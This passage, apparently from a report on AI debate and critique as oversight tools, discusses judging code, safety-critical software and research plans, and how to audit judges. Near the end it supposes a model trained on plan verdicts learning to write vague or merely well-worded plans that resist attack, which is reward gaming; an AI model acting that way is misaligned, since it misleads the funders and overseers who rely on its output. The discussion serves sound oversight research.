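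Running the code on an input doesn't settle what the output should be. If the specification is unclear about whether to count the last day of a rental, two models may disagree without either making a mistake. Someone who knows what the customer wants has to decide, and can then add the case to the test suite. A debate could help that person notice the ambiguity, but it can't determine what the customer wants.

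Errors matter most in software that controls something dangerous. A critic can miss a fault, and a security hole may depend on one line. For a small, critical part of the program, such as the code that limits the dose in a radiotherapy machine, formal proof may be worth the effort, though people would still have to confirm that the formal statement describes the limit they want. For an internal tool whose mistakes are easy to reverse, the tests and one critique should be enough.

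### Judging a research plan

A research plan contains very different kinds of claims, so no single check suits all of them. Some can be checked directly with little effort, without a debate. Suppose researchers plan to compare two teaching methods with 200 students each and expect the pass rate to rise from 50% to 55%. A standard calculation shows that they need about 1,560 students per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, so the planned study is far too small. A small pilot could also show whether enough students will take part.

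Other claims can be narrowed to something a judge can assess. For example, a critic might object that the teachers who volunteered for the new method were already getting better results, and a reader with modest training can check whether the plan deals with this. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could reveal such hidden assumptions and confounding factors, but they did not test this. It seems reasonable to run narrow checks for common design faults, followed by one open-ended critique.

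Whether the plan is the best use of a year's funding is a different kind of question, because it depends on many weak considerations and on what the funder values, and no final step settles it. A debate could be used to list the considerations, but experienced people should record their opinions separately and then make the decision.

The audit is difficult because nobody knows the right verdict for most plans. Developers could take sound plans, add known flaws to some of them, such as removing the control group, and measure whether critiques help judges tell the flawed plans from the sound ones. To check verdicts on overall quality, they would have to compare the judge with experts. If two experts agree on only 70% of plans, a judge that agrees with an expert on 70% has done about as well as the comparison can show. Developers could also use the results of past projects as labels, but that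 sample would be biased because the plans funders rejected have no results.

Using verdicts on research plans as a training reward would go well beyond the evidence. A model could learn to write plans that are hard to attack, perhaps because they are cautious, vague or merely well worded. For now, the evidence better supports giving critiques to the people who decide on the plans. If a plan could cause serious harm or its results would inform a safety decision, those people also need evidence that doesn't come from the models, such as a pilot run by a separate team.
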